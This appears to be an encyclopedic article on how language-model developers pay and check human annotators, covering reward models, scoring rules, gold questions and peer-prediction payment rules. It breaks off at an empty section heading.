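# Paying and Questioning Annotators Who Have Their Own Interests: Incentives, Contracts and Auctions in Language-Model Alignment

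## What is being asked of annotators, and why might they not report what they think?

Companies that build language models train them first on large bodies of text and then on human judgments. A model trained only on the text writes fluently but also reproduces the falsehoods and abuse in it. To fix this, developers pay people to compare, score, correct or write answers, and then adjust the model to fit what those people submitted. These people are called *annotators*, as are AI systems that do the same job. Annotators have their own interests. They may want to finish quickly or keep the work, and some care how the model will treat a particular subject. Research on annotation incentives draws on contract theory, auction theory and voting theory to look for questions, checks and payments that make it in annotators' best interest to answer accurately.

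### From one click to a trained model

An annotator sees a prompt, such as a question about how to remove a red wine stain from a wool rug, and two answers written by a model. One recommends blotting with cold water. The other recommends bleach, in a friendlier tone. She picks the answer she thinks is better, and the developer records the prompt *x*, the answers *y₁* and *y₂*, and a label for her choice. If several annotators judge the same pair, the developer may combine their labels, for instance by majority vote.

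From many such records the developer fits a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score *r(x, y)*. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y_1))}{\exp(r(x,y_1)) + \exp(r(x,y_2))}$$

The left-hand side is the chance that an annotator prefers the first answer, which depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 for the first answer gives 73 percent and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. The developer picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable by minimising the average of −log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)), where σ is the logistic function (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

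If 88 percent of careful annotators prefer blotting, the fitted gap in scores is 2. If half the labels come from careless annotators who guess, blotting wins only 69 percent of the time and the gap shrinks to 0.8. Guessing doesn't reverse the scores, but a large enough group that always clicks the same way can.

In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is the expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

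$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ the starting model, *D* a measure of the distance between them and λ the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, training tends to find odd answers that the reward model scores too highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the same pairs without a separate reward model, so it depends on the same clicks.

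### Three sources of misreporting

An annotator's *report* is the label she submits. It can differ from what she thinks because judging carefully takes effort that nobody sees. Reading two long answers and looking up the facts takes minutes, while a click takes a second, and the developer receives the same kind of label either way. Pay rules can add to the temptation to rush by making slow, careful readers lose money. In *Humans in the machine*, a freelance communications expert told bianet that her client slashed the time for each task and that she and her colleagues were not paid for tasks that ran over.

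Private information is a separate problem. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* reports that annotators told The Guardian they had to assess medical answers they weren't qualified to judge. Such an annotator knows she is unsure, but her label looks the same as a doctor's. Beliefs can be private too. A pharmacist may be certain that an answer has the dose wrong but expect the reviewer to think it right. She then has to choose between reporting the error and giving the label she expects the reviewer to accept.

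An annotator may also have a personal stake in how the model behaves. Someone with strong views on gun control can favour whichever answer leans her way, even if it is otherwise bad. Rawat lists strategic, ideologically motivated and inattentive labelers among the reasons to treat feedback as a mechanism design problem. The job itself can also create a stake. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports an allegation that workers at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, were training a system that could replace them. That would give them a motive for sabotage, but it isn't evidence that anyone has attempted it.

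Fixing one of these problems can leave another untouched or make it worse. A bonus for matching known answers gives a lazy annotator a reason to read, but it doesn't give an unqualified one medical knowledge, and it encourages the pharmacist to guess what the checker believes. An entrance exam would show who knows medicine, but someone who passes it can still click at random afterward. A partisan can pass the exam, earn the bonus by carefully judging the checked items on rugs and recipes, and still slant the political comparisons, for which the developer has no answer key. If the developer found a training rule that no partisan could exploit, an annotator with no stake in the model would gain nothing by lying, but she would also gain nothing by reading, so clicking at random would still take the least effort.

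### The vocabulary of incentives

In economics, the *principal* is the party that wants the work done and sets the terms. In annotation this is usually the developer, who announces how it will pay before the annotator decides how hard to work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who weighs the value of her pay against the burden of her effort and chooses the level of effort that leaves her best off. *Moral hazard* arises when effort is a burden to her and the principal cannot see how hard she works. If she is paid a flat dollar per comparison, for example, she earns the same dollar by flipping a coin.

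A payment rule is *incentive compatible* when the behaviour the principal wants is also the annotator's best choice. Suppose careful labelling costs her the equivalent of 50 cents per comparison, an expert checks one comparison in ten, and a careful label passes the check 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a guess. Being careful then raises her chance of a bonus by 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 percentage points, so the bonus must exceed $12.50 to make careful labelling her best choice.

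*Individual rationality* is the further condition that taking part leaves the annotator no worse off than staying out. If she could earn 80 cents elsewhere in the same time, after subtracting the cost of her effort, this job must give her at least as much. A $12.50 bonus is worth about $1.13 on average to a careful annotator, or 63 cents net of effort, so the principal must add about 18 cents of base pay or she will decline.

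An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone. If annotators earn money by matching one another, everyone clicking the first answer without reading it is an equilibrium, because a lone careful reader would match less often and earn less. A rule is *strategyproof* if each annotator does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. A majority vote between two answers is strategyproof when people only want their favourite to win, because voting for the other answer can never help their favourite. Averaging ratings is not strategyproof, because an annotator who thinks an answer deserves 6 out of 10, and expects the only other rating to be 3, gets the average she wants by reporting 9.

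### Accurate by whose standard?

All these definitions assume that the principal knows what it wants from annotators, but developers have often left that vague. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play.

Under the *extension* model, annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them freely. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. If an annotator agreed with the researchers' own labels less than 75 percent of the time, they treated this as a ground for "soft" rejection.

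Under the *evidence* model, annotators give the designers new information, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Anthropic's researchers roughly followed this model in 2022, when they let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues, and did not filter on agreement, apart from banning a few people whose data were very poor.

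In the *authority* model, annotators act as a small legislature whose decisions bind the developer. They have this authority because they are a random or representative sample of the public and because the developer has agreed to be bound.

The standard for an accurate report depends on the role. The questions in the table are adapted from Coyne's examples, and the standards follow from his account.

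| Role of the annotator | A question that suits it | What an accurate report matches | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | The designers' own answer | Noise |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this advice on a medicine's dose correct? | The fact | Somebody is wrong |
| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to repeat a swear word from a song? | The community's view, or the annotator's own view as one member of a sample | The spread of opinion that the developer wants to measure |
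| Authority | Should the model take a stance on a disputed election? | The annotator's own considered decision | A conflict for a fair voting rule to settle |

A payment rule can therefore do harm even when it works as intended. A bonus for matching the developer's labels pushes annotators to imitate the developer. This is right for questions of tone, but for questions of offence it suppresses the differences of opinion that the developer was paying to learn about, so Coyne advises against using designer labels or agreement scores to test annotators in such cases. He recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own way of choosing, instructing and checking annotators. The same should hold for pay, because a single bonus scheme for a whole project will suit some of its questions badly.

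Vague instructions cause problems even when annotators are diligent and have no stake in the outcome. The InstructGPT team told annotators to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but did not make clear whether to judge this by company policy, community standards or their own understanding of the words. Coyne thinks such wording may partly explain the low agreement between annotators that is common in this field. Bonuses cannot fix this, because the annotators do not know what they are supposed to be accurate about.

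### Why preferences are harder to check than pictures

An inspector can check the label on a photograph by looking at the photograph. If the label is "dog" and the animal is a cat, the annotator made a mistake. An inspector can't check a preference this way, because two careful people can read the same pair of answers and honestly choose differently.

Careless annotators are hard to detect partly because careful people often disagree. If 55 percent of careful people prefer the first answer, a careful annotator and a careful expert will agree 50.5 percent of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), while an annotator who flips a coin will agree with the expert 50 percent of the time. If 90 percent prefer it, the careful pair will agree 82 percent of the time, so it takes far fewer comparisons to identify the coin-flipper.

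*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much checking this requires, using a model in which each annotator judges some share of items carefully and guesses the rest. The model unrealistically assumes that the inspector knows the true preference probability for every pair. Even with that advantage, on three of the four preference datasets, the inspector needed between 100 and 500 checked items per annotator to reduce the risk of a wrong verdict to a reasonable level. The fourth had mostly clear-cut comparisons and needed far fewer. For someone who labels 1,000 items a week, a weekly review would mean rechecking a few hundred of them. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a company able to pay experts for that much checking could have them do the labeling instead, but would then need a way to check the experts' labels.

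The developer also cannot judge individual annotators by how the model turns out. Before training begins, it mixes each annotator's labels with those of many others, and often with AI-generated data. The results arrive late, as scores on dozens of tests, and a bad score cannot be traced to one person. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work that found noise rates above 20 percent in many preference datasets. Such rates are little help in identifying motive, since tired, ignorant and dishonest annotators can all produce the same errors.

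Pooling has another effect, even if every annotator is honest. Suppose 60 percent of annotators sincerely prefer one answer and 40 percent the other. The Bradley-Terry fit assigns a score gap of about 0.4, a mild preference that may describe none of the annotators. Rawat points out that a reward model fitted to pooled labels is a rule for weighing people against one another, whether or not anyone chose it as one.

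### How companies pay and check annotators now

Annotation has become a large trade. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages a little over $130 each. Much of the work now goes beyond picking the better of two answers. A computer can test whether code runs, but there is no objective test of a financial analysis or advertising copy. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who describe in detail what good work in their field looks like, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). One of them, a former journalist with the pseudonym Katya, joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of marking criteria, and each task took hours.

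Pay rates vary widely. The advertisement that first led Katya to Mercor offered $45 an hour and up. GlobalLogic paid US workers who rated Google's AI $16 to $21 an hour, according to Guardian reporting cited in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. Its more specialised "super raters" at first earned $28 to $32, Outlook Business reported, while later recruits hired through outside contractors earned $18 to $22. Google told The Guardian that such ratings help it measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models, so these ratings may not be used to train a reward model. At Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, pay is set by project, and workers told The Guardian that it was lower than advertised, as the Hungarian site Qubit reported in *Emberek százezrei kapnak fizetést azért, hogy a te családi Facebook-fotóid alapján tanítsák* (2026).

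Mercor required Katya to install monitoring software, and other workers reviewed her tasks after she submitted them. Outlier uses a tool called Hubstaff, which takes screenshots of workers' browsers to check which sites they visit. A screenshot can show that a worker had the task open, or had a chatbot open beside it, but not whether she weighed the two answers. Of these checks, only the later review bears on the quality of her judgment. In their paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, say that current practice relies on an "honor code" or on cumbersome checking by experts. Their evidence of cheating is a single Reddit post by someone who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 from Outlier and complained of people who "tried to cheat and scam the system". Workers complain about the checks too. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications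 Workers of America union on data workers in the United States, lists unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure among their grievances.

Employers elsewhere often use a cheaper incentive, the prospect of more work for people who do it well. Annotation projects seem poorly placed to offer this. Katya's project stopped two days after she joined, and a supervisor announced some days later that it was over. Vermes, in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, describes a PhD graduate who accepted a Mercor offer of $55 an hour and learned two weeks after her first project that the contract was ending. None of these reports measured label quality. But an annotator who expects the project to end next week, however well she works, has little reason to protect a reputation for care, so pay for the current task has to provide nearly all of the incentive.

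## How can annotators be paid when some answers can be checked?

When a developer knows some of the right answers, it can tie pay to accuracy, as with the $12.50 bonus in the earlier example. But this bonus gives an annotator no way to show how sure she is. A pharmacist who is 99 percent sure that an answer has the dose right will choose it, and so will a colleague who is 51 percent sure. The developer could ask each of them for a percentage, but whether they give an honest one depends on how it affects their pay.

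### Paying for an honest percentage

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a stated probability, together with what proves to be true, into a score, which the developer can pay out as money. The rule is *proper* if an annotator can expect no higher score than she gets by stating what she really believes. It is *strictly proper* if every other statement lowers her expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write the condition as

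$$S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q)$$

where *Q* is her belief, *P* is her report, and *S(P, Q)* is the score she expects if she believes *Q* and reports *P*. Under a strictly proper rule the two sides are equal only when *P* = *Q*.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first such rule to Brier, who in 1950 wanted one that a dishonest forecaster could not play. His quadratic rule depends on the squared error. Let *p* be the stated probability that the first answer is correct, and let *y* be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Written so that higher is better, the score is

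$$1 - (p-y)^2$$

An annotator who is 70 percent sure and reports 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of scoring 0.91 and a 30 percent chance of scoring 0.51, which averages 0.79. If she claims to be certain, she scores either 1 or 0 and averages 0.70. Her expected score for any report *p* is 0.79 − (*p* − 0.7)², so exaggerating or hedging lowers it.

The logarithmic rule, which dates from 1952, gives her log *p* if the first answer is correct and log(1 − *p*) if it isn't. It is also strictly proper, but it is awkward as a wage because there is no limit to how much she can lose for a confident mistake. The table compares both rules with two simpler ones for the same annotator, who is 70 percent sure.

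| Her report | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule | Pay 1 if the likelier answer is right | Pay the probability she gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | −0.61 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.76 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −∞ | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Paying only for the more likely answer is proper, since lying never helps her, but it isn't strictly proper. Every report above 0.5 earns her the same 0.70, so she has no reason to report her actual belief. The rule in the last column is worse because it pays her most for claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery call this rule the linear score and warn against it "despite its intuitive appeal".

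Paying for honest percentages is expensive, though. In the earlier example, careful reading costs the annotator 50 cents and raises her confidence from 50 to 90 percent. Her expected quadratic score is 0.91 if she reads and 0.75 if she doesn't. With one comparison in ten checked, a full score must be worth at least $31.25 to cover her effort, compared with $12.50 for the plain bonus. An annotator who reads nothing and truthfully reports 50 percent every time would collect about $2.34 per comparison. The developer could subtract a fixed amount from every score without weakening the incentive to report honestly, but a confident mistake would then leave the annotator owing money, and crowdsourcing platforms generally don't let clients fine people.

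### Double or nothing

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, looked for a rule that pays as little as possible to people who contribute nothing. They don't ask for percentages. The annotator answers each question or skips it by choosing "I'm not sure", and the developer wants her to answer only when her confidence is above some threshold *T*. Her pay depends on *gold questions*, items whose answers the developer already knows and scatters at random among the ordinary ones. With *G* gold questions, a minimum payment μ_min and a maximum μ_max, she receives

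$$\mu_{\min} + (\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\min})\,T^{G}\,\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_G$$

where each α is 1/*T* for a correct gold answer, 1 for a skipped one and 0 for a wrong one. If *T* is one half, there are three gold questions and pay runs from zero to 80 cents, the rule is simple to explain. The reward starts at 10 cents, each correct gold answer doubles it, and a single wrong one wipes it out.

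Suppose the annotator's confidence in her best answer is *p*. If the question is a gold one, answering multiplies her expected pay by *p*/*T*, while skipping leaves it unchanged. She therefore expects to earn more by answering when *p* is above *T* and by skipping when it is below. She doesn't know which questions are gold, so the same reasoning applies to all of them. With *T* at 0.75, giving an answer she holds at 90 percent confidence multiplies her expected pay by 1.2, and giving one she holds at 70 percent multiplies it by 0.93. When a question has only two possible answers, her confidence in the more likely one is always at least one half, so *T* must be above one half for her ever to have a reason to skip.

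Shah and Zhou's rule cuts an annotator's pay to zero for one mistake, and they prove that it is the only incentive-compatible rule that meets a much milder requirement. The requirement, which they call "no free lunch", is that she gets the minimum pay if *every* gold question she attempted is wrong. The proof starts from an annotator whose confidence is exactly *T*. She must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so *T* times the pay for a right answer plus (1 − *T*) times the pay for a wrong one must equal the pay for a skip, whatever happened on the other gold questions. Now suppose she got one gold question wrong and skipped the rest. No free lunch sets her pay to the minimum, which can be taken as zero. If she answers a second question instead of skipping it, the weighted average of her two possible payments must still be zero, and since neither can be negative, both are zero.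 She therefore gets nothing even if her second answer is right, and the same step applies to each further question she answers.

An additive rule pays a fixed sum for each correct gold answer, *T* times that sum for each skip and nothing for an error. This is also incentive compatible, but an annotator who guesses randomly on every two-answer question expects half the maximum, or 40 cents in the example. Under the multiplicative rule she expects 10 cents, and this amount halves with each additional gold question. Skipping everything also earns 10 cents under that rule. Shah and Zhou show that no incentive-compatible rule can pay only the minimum for skipping everything, because an annotator who knows none of the answers would then do better to guess.

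The proof assumes that annotators know how confident they are, judge each question independently and care only about their average pay. The last assumption matters more as the number of gold questions grows. A careful annotator who answers everything and is right 90 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of making no errors on three gold questions, but only a 12 percent chance with twenty. Shah and Zhou reply that people on these platforms do tens to hundreds of small tasks a day, so their luck evens out. That seems fair for tasks worth a few dimes, but it would hardly reassure a specialist who spends hours on each item.

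Shah and Zhou's own trial, on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, covered nine labelling tasks, with 35 annotators for each task under each of three payment schemes. A much smaller share of attempted answers were wrong under the multiplicative rule than under a flat payment per correct answer, at similar or lower cost. But the annotators on the flat payment had no skip button, so the trial can't separate the effect of the button from the effect of the pay. Shah and Zhou call the trial preliminary, and they doubt that people fully understand a payment rule after only a few tasks.

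### Finding gold among preferences

In Shah and Zhou's setting, each question has one right answer, such as whether a photograph shows the Golden Gate Bridge. Most comparisons between two chatbot answers have no single right answer, and if careful annotators split 55 to 45 on a gold question, almost half of them would fail it. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on golden questions, derive two criteria from this. Nearly all careful people should agree on the answer to a gold question, and the question should have the same format as the ordinary items and come from the same distribution, so that annotators treat it no differently.

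To find such pairs cheaply, Liu and colleagues use an already trained reward model. For each unlabelled pair, the model estimates the probability *p̂* that people would prefer the first answer. The certainty of the pair is 2 × |½ − *p̂*|, which runs from 0 when the two answers are equally likely to be preferred to 1 when the model is certain which one people would prefer. The developer ranks the pairs by certainty and takes the top ones, ideally with human experts removing mistakes. They suggest using a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred.

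This method depends on the reward model being right when it is confident. Liu and colleagues compared the predictions of one model, from the Skywork family, with the recorded preferences in six datasets. In most of the datasets, the model matched the recorded preference more than 90 percent of the time on the tenth of pairs where it was most certain. It did worse on the full sets, and two other reward models showed the same pattern. The test somewhat favored the method. GPT-4, not people, had rated the answers in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. For two others, Liu and colleagues dropped ties or pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe, which removed some of the hardest cases.

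Agreement of 90 percent also isn't enough for double-or-nothing pay. Even at 95 percent, a careful annotator would match all of twenty gold answers only 36 percent of the time. A developer with imperfect gold answers needs a rule that allows a few misses, such as the contract from Liu and colleagues, which pays a bonus when an overall estimate of the annotator's care exceeds a threshold.

### Ninety people on Prolific

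Liu and colleagues then tried their gold questions on 90 annotators from Prolific, a website that supplies study participants. Each annotator judged nine pairs of answers to requests such as how to smuggle weapons through customs, and picked the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions. All the annotators knew that a bonus worth half the base pay depended on an attention check that looked like the other questions.

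For 45 of the annotators, the two gold questions were ordinary pairs that the reward model had rated as near-certain. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added sentence that identified each as an attention check and gave the response to select. Survey researchers often use such instructed questions. Liu and colleagues then measured how often annotators' choices on the other seven pairs agreed with the answers recorded in the dataset.

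| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who passed both | Accuracy of those who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of question separated more accurate annotators from less accurate ones, and the real questions did so better. The differences are small in absolute terms. On seven questions, a gap of 11.1 points is less than one answer per person, and the real questions' advantage over the instructed ones is less than a third of an answer. One of the instructed questions was also flawed. Its added sentence told annotators to select a response full of advice on humiliating an ex online, although the general instruction was to pick the safer response. Someone who conscientiously followed the general instruction would have failed the check.

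Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that a gold question can sort people by how well they were already working. It gives no evidence that the bonus made anyone try harder, because both groups had the same bonus and no group worked without one. Liu and colleagues write that the larger gap suggests the real gold questions had a stronger influence on behaviour, but the design can't show that. For the effect of money, they cite an earlier study by Harris (2011), which found that rewards tied to gold questions improved accuracy.

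### Spotting the gold

An annotator who can recognise the gold questions can save her effort for them. *All That Glitters Is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) describes how a group of annotators could identify them together because a gold set is small. An ordinary item may go to three people, but a developer with a hundred gold questions and a thousand annotators has to show each gold question to many of them. If the annotators pool what they have seen, the gold questions stand out because they recur more often. The version of the attack in a 2019 follow-up, *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, needs only a browser plug-in, a shared server and a machine-learning system that flags likely gold questions.

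The natural defence is to keep making new gold items. An older method makes them by altering items that already have labels, and people audit the results. Liu and colleagues' method also looks well suited to this, since a reward model can easily pick a new set from every batch. But Checco, Bates and Demartini found in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020) that their attack still worked against various kinds of randomisation and automatic generation. Selecting gold with a reward model may also create another weakness, because an annotator with a similar model could score the pairs herself and work out which are likely to be gold, without accomplices.

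In the same 2020 paper, however, annotators who used the plug-in spent more time on the flagged questions without neglecting the others, and the overall quality of their work improved. Counting on this would be risky, because an annotator who came to trust the flags and wanted only the bonus would have no financial reason to read the other questions.

Another response is to tell annotators which questions are gold. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* describes testing annotators with such questions in labelling tasks where effort can vary, such as finding the objects in an image. Testing them both at the start and at regular intervals sustained quality better than doing only one, and warnings and bonuses tied to the results improved it further. Visible gold works partly as training, because it gives annotators feedback on what a good label looks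 like, but it can't show how they behave when they know that nobody is checking.

### Care on the close cases

Liu and colleagues' method has a harder problem, which would remain even if nobody could tell which questions were gold. Their two criteria conflict, because a set of unusually clear pairs is not a fair sample of the whole. An annotator who skims every pair, clicks the right answer when it is obvious and guesses when it isn't will pass nearly every gold question. If 30 percent of the pairs are obvious at a glance, she will be guessing on the other 70 percent. The Prolific experiment could not have detected this strategy, because Liu and colleagues also chose the seven ordinary pairs for having fairly clear answers.

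Their model rules out this behaviour by assuming that an annotator judges the same share of every kind of item with care. This share is her *commitment level*. They leave for future work the question of which annotators take less care with which kinds of item. A developer also has the most to learn from the close pairs, since a reward model can already predict the labels on the clearest pairs, which is how those pairs were chosen as gold questions.

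Checking annotators on clear gold pairs has some value, because an annotator can't know that a pair is clear until she has read some of it, so the check at least makes her look. That may be enough for questions of tone, where most of the work is reading both answers. It helps much less when one answer contains a plausible but false statement about a drug, which she would have to look up.

The developer could instead have experts judge some close pairs, ask annotators what share of experts would prefer the first answer, and score them with the quadratic rule against one expert picked at random. Annotators would then do best by reporting honestly even when experts are split, but they would gain very little by reading the answers. On a pair that divides the experts 55 to 45, an annotator who reads both answers and reports 0.55 expects to score only 0.0025 more than one who reports 0.5 without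 reading. If one in ten such pairs is checked, a full score would have to be worth $2,000 to cover 50 cents of effort. In a batch that mixes close and clear pairs, an annotator doesn't know beforehand which are close, so her incentive to read comes almost entirely from the chance that the next pair is clear.

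## How can annotators be paid when no answer can be checked?

A developer who knows none of the right answers can still compare annotators' answers. Payment rules that score one person's answer against other people's are called *peer prediction*. They suit matters of opinion, which have no answer key, and matters of fact that would cost too much to look up.

### Paying people to agree

The simplest rule gives two annotators the same item and pays both if their labels match. Suppose they label chatbot answers "safe" or "unsafe", 80 percent of the answers are safe, and a careful annotator labels either kind correctly 90 percent of the time. Two careful annotators are both right on 81 percent of items and both wrong on 1 percent, so they match on 82 percent. Two annotators who always click "safe" without reading the answers match on every item, so they get paid more often than the careful pair.

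Paying for agreement can also fail even when everyone else is honest. An annotator who judges an answer unsafe has to consider how likely her partner is to agree. If 80 percent of answers are safe, the chance is 65 percent, and she earns more by answering honestly. If 95 percent are safe, many of the answers that look unsafe to her are actually safe, and the chance falls to 36 percent. She would then earn more by clicking "safe", and the developer would lose the rare warnings it most needs.

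Numerical reports have the same weakness. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) describes asking people for a statistic, such as a restaurant's average customer rating, and paying them more the closer their reports are to each other. A diner with a private reason to doubt the usual figure does best to report what she thinks others will say.

### The prediction behind a label

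In 2005 Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed scoring the prediction that a label implies instead of whether the two labels match. In the example with 80 percent safe answers, an annotator who honestly says "unsafe" should expect a 65 percent chance that her partner says "unsafe", compared with 12 percent if she honestly says "safe". The developer converts her label into the corresponding percentage and scores it against her partner's label with a proper scoring rule, such as the quadratic rule from the last section. Under a proper rule, her expected pay is highest when the prediction matches her true belief, so she does best to choose the label that implies it.

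An annotator who thinks the answer is unsafe earns 0.77 on average if she says so and 0.49 if she labels it "safe". Honesty still earns her more when 95 percent of answers are safe, because "unsafe" then implies a prediction of only 36 percent, which is what she believes. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) credits this rule as the first to make honesty a strict equilibrium without verification, meaning that anyone who deviates alone earns less.

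However, the developer must know how common unsafe answers are and how often careful annotators err, which is much of what it hoped to learn. The rule also fails to discourage blind clicking, since each label earns 0.985 if everyone always says "safe", while honest annotators average 0.86. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016), Jurca and Faltings proved in 2005 that this problem is unavoidable with two annotators, one item and two possible labels. In that setting, any rule that asks only for labels and makes honesty an equilibrium has another equilibrium that pays more and in which the labels carry no information.

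### Answers that are more common than people expect

Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, from 2004, doesn't require the developer to know these probabilities. Each annotator gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. For answer *k* she earns

$$\log \frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

where *x̄* is the share of people who gave that answer and *ȳ* is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. A second payment scores her predictions against the actual shares.

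Suppose 30 percent of annotators find a joke offensive, but everyone predicted 20 percent would. Calling it offensive earns log(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, while calling it inoffensive earns log(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. The minority earns more because its answer was more common than people expected.

Annotators can expect to earn more by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who finds the joke offensive will usually expect more people to find it offensive than someone who doesn't would. She therefore thinks the average prediction will underestimate how many people share her view, so giving that view is her best answer even if she expects most people to disagree. If everyone instead says "safe" and predicts that everyone will, the answer earns log 1, which is zero.

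This argument requires annotators to start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and to differ only because of what each has seen. Prelec's guarantee also requires an infinite number of participants. Later versions need far fewer, according to *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019), but most still require predictions. Shnayder and colleagues think rules that require only labels are more likely to be adopted, because forms for reporting beliefs are cumbersome and people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

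### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

Annotators usually label many items, and Dasgupta and Ghosh used this in 2013 to remove the reward for labelling items without looking at them. When two annotators label the same item, the developer pays each one unit if their labels match. It then compares one annotator's label on a second item with the other's label on a third, and deducts one unit if those match. The annotators don't know which items will be used for the payment and which for the deduction.

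In the example, a careful annotator says "safe" 74 percent of the time. Two careful annotators will therefore match on unrelated items with probability 0.74² + 0.26², or 0.6152, and each earns on average

$$0.82 - 0.6152 = 0.2048$$

Two annotators who always click "safe" match every time, both on the same item and on different items, so each earns 1 − 1 = 0. An annotator who always clicks "safe" while her partner answers honestly also earns nothing on average, because she matches her partner 74 percent of the time whether or not the items are the same. Any other way of answering that ignores the item also earns nothing on average. If careful work costs an annotator 50 cents, each unit of the score must pay at least $2.44 to cover it.

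With two labels, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is *strongly truthful*, meaning that two annotators earn more by both reporting honestly than by any other pair of strategies, except that they earn the same if both always swap the labels. The proof assumes that when one annotator labels an item "unsafe", the other is more likely to do the same, and that the items are independent and look alike before anyone reads them.

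The rule often fails when there are more than two labels. If annotators mark answers from 1 to 5, someone who thinks an answer deserves a 4 can expect her partner to give it a 5 more often than usual, but the rule treats a 4 and a 5 like any other mismatch. Both would earn more by reporting every 4 as a 5. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 marks that students in online courses gave one another's work on 104 questions. The condition that rules out such merging held for about a third of the questions with three possible marks and for none of those with more than three.

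Their *correlated agreement* rule counts two labels as a match whenever one makes the other more likely, so a 4 and a 5 can match. The developer has to know which labels go together, but not the exact probabilities. It can estimate which ones do from a large batch of reports, but the guarantee is then only approximate.

Kong's determinant-based rule requires no such knowledge. The developer divides the items that two annotators share into two groups. With two labels, the developer counts in each group the items that both called safe (*a*), those that both called unsafe (*d*) and the two kinds of disagreement (*b* and *c*), then computes *ad* − *bc* for each group and pays the product of the two results. If one annotator uses only one label, both results are zero. If she randomly flips a fifth of her labels, each result falls on average to 60 percent of its former value, and her pay to 36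 percent. These percentages are the same whatever her partner does, so honesty is her best choice even if the partner is careless.

Kong's guarantee holds with as few as four shared items when there are two labels. But with four items, two careful annotators in the example would be paid only about one time in twenty, so the payment would have to be about $48 to cover $2 of effort. Larger batches make the pay steadier.

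| Rule | What the annotator submits | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | A label | Each annotator thinks her own label is her partner's likeliest | Honesty is an equilibrium, but blind clicking can pay more |
| Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser | A label | The developer knows the beliefs that annotators share | Honesty is a strict equilibrium, but blind clicking can pay more |
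| Bayesian truth serum | A label and a prediction | Annotators share prior beliefs and are very numerous | Honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays more |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Labels on several items | Two positively correlated labels; similar, independent items | Honesty pays more than anything except a joint swap of labels |
| Correlated agreement | Labels on several items | The developer knows which labels go together; similar, independent items | Nothing pays more than honesty, and blind clicking pays less |
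| Determinant-based | Labels on at least twice as many items as there are labels | Similar, independent items; each annotator treats all items the same way | Honesty is best whatever others do, and pays more than blind clicking |

### Three linked comparisons

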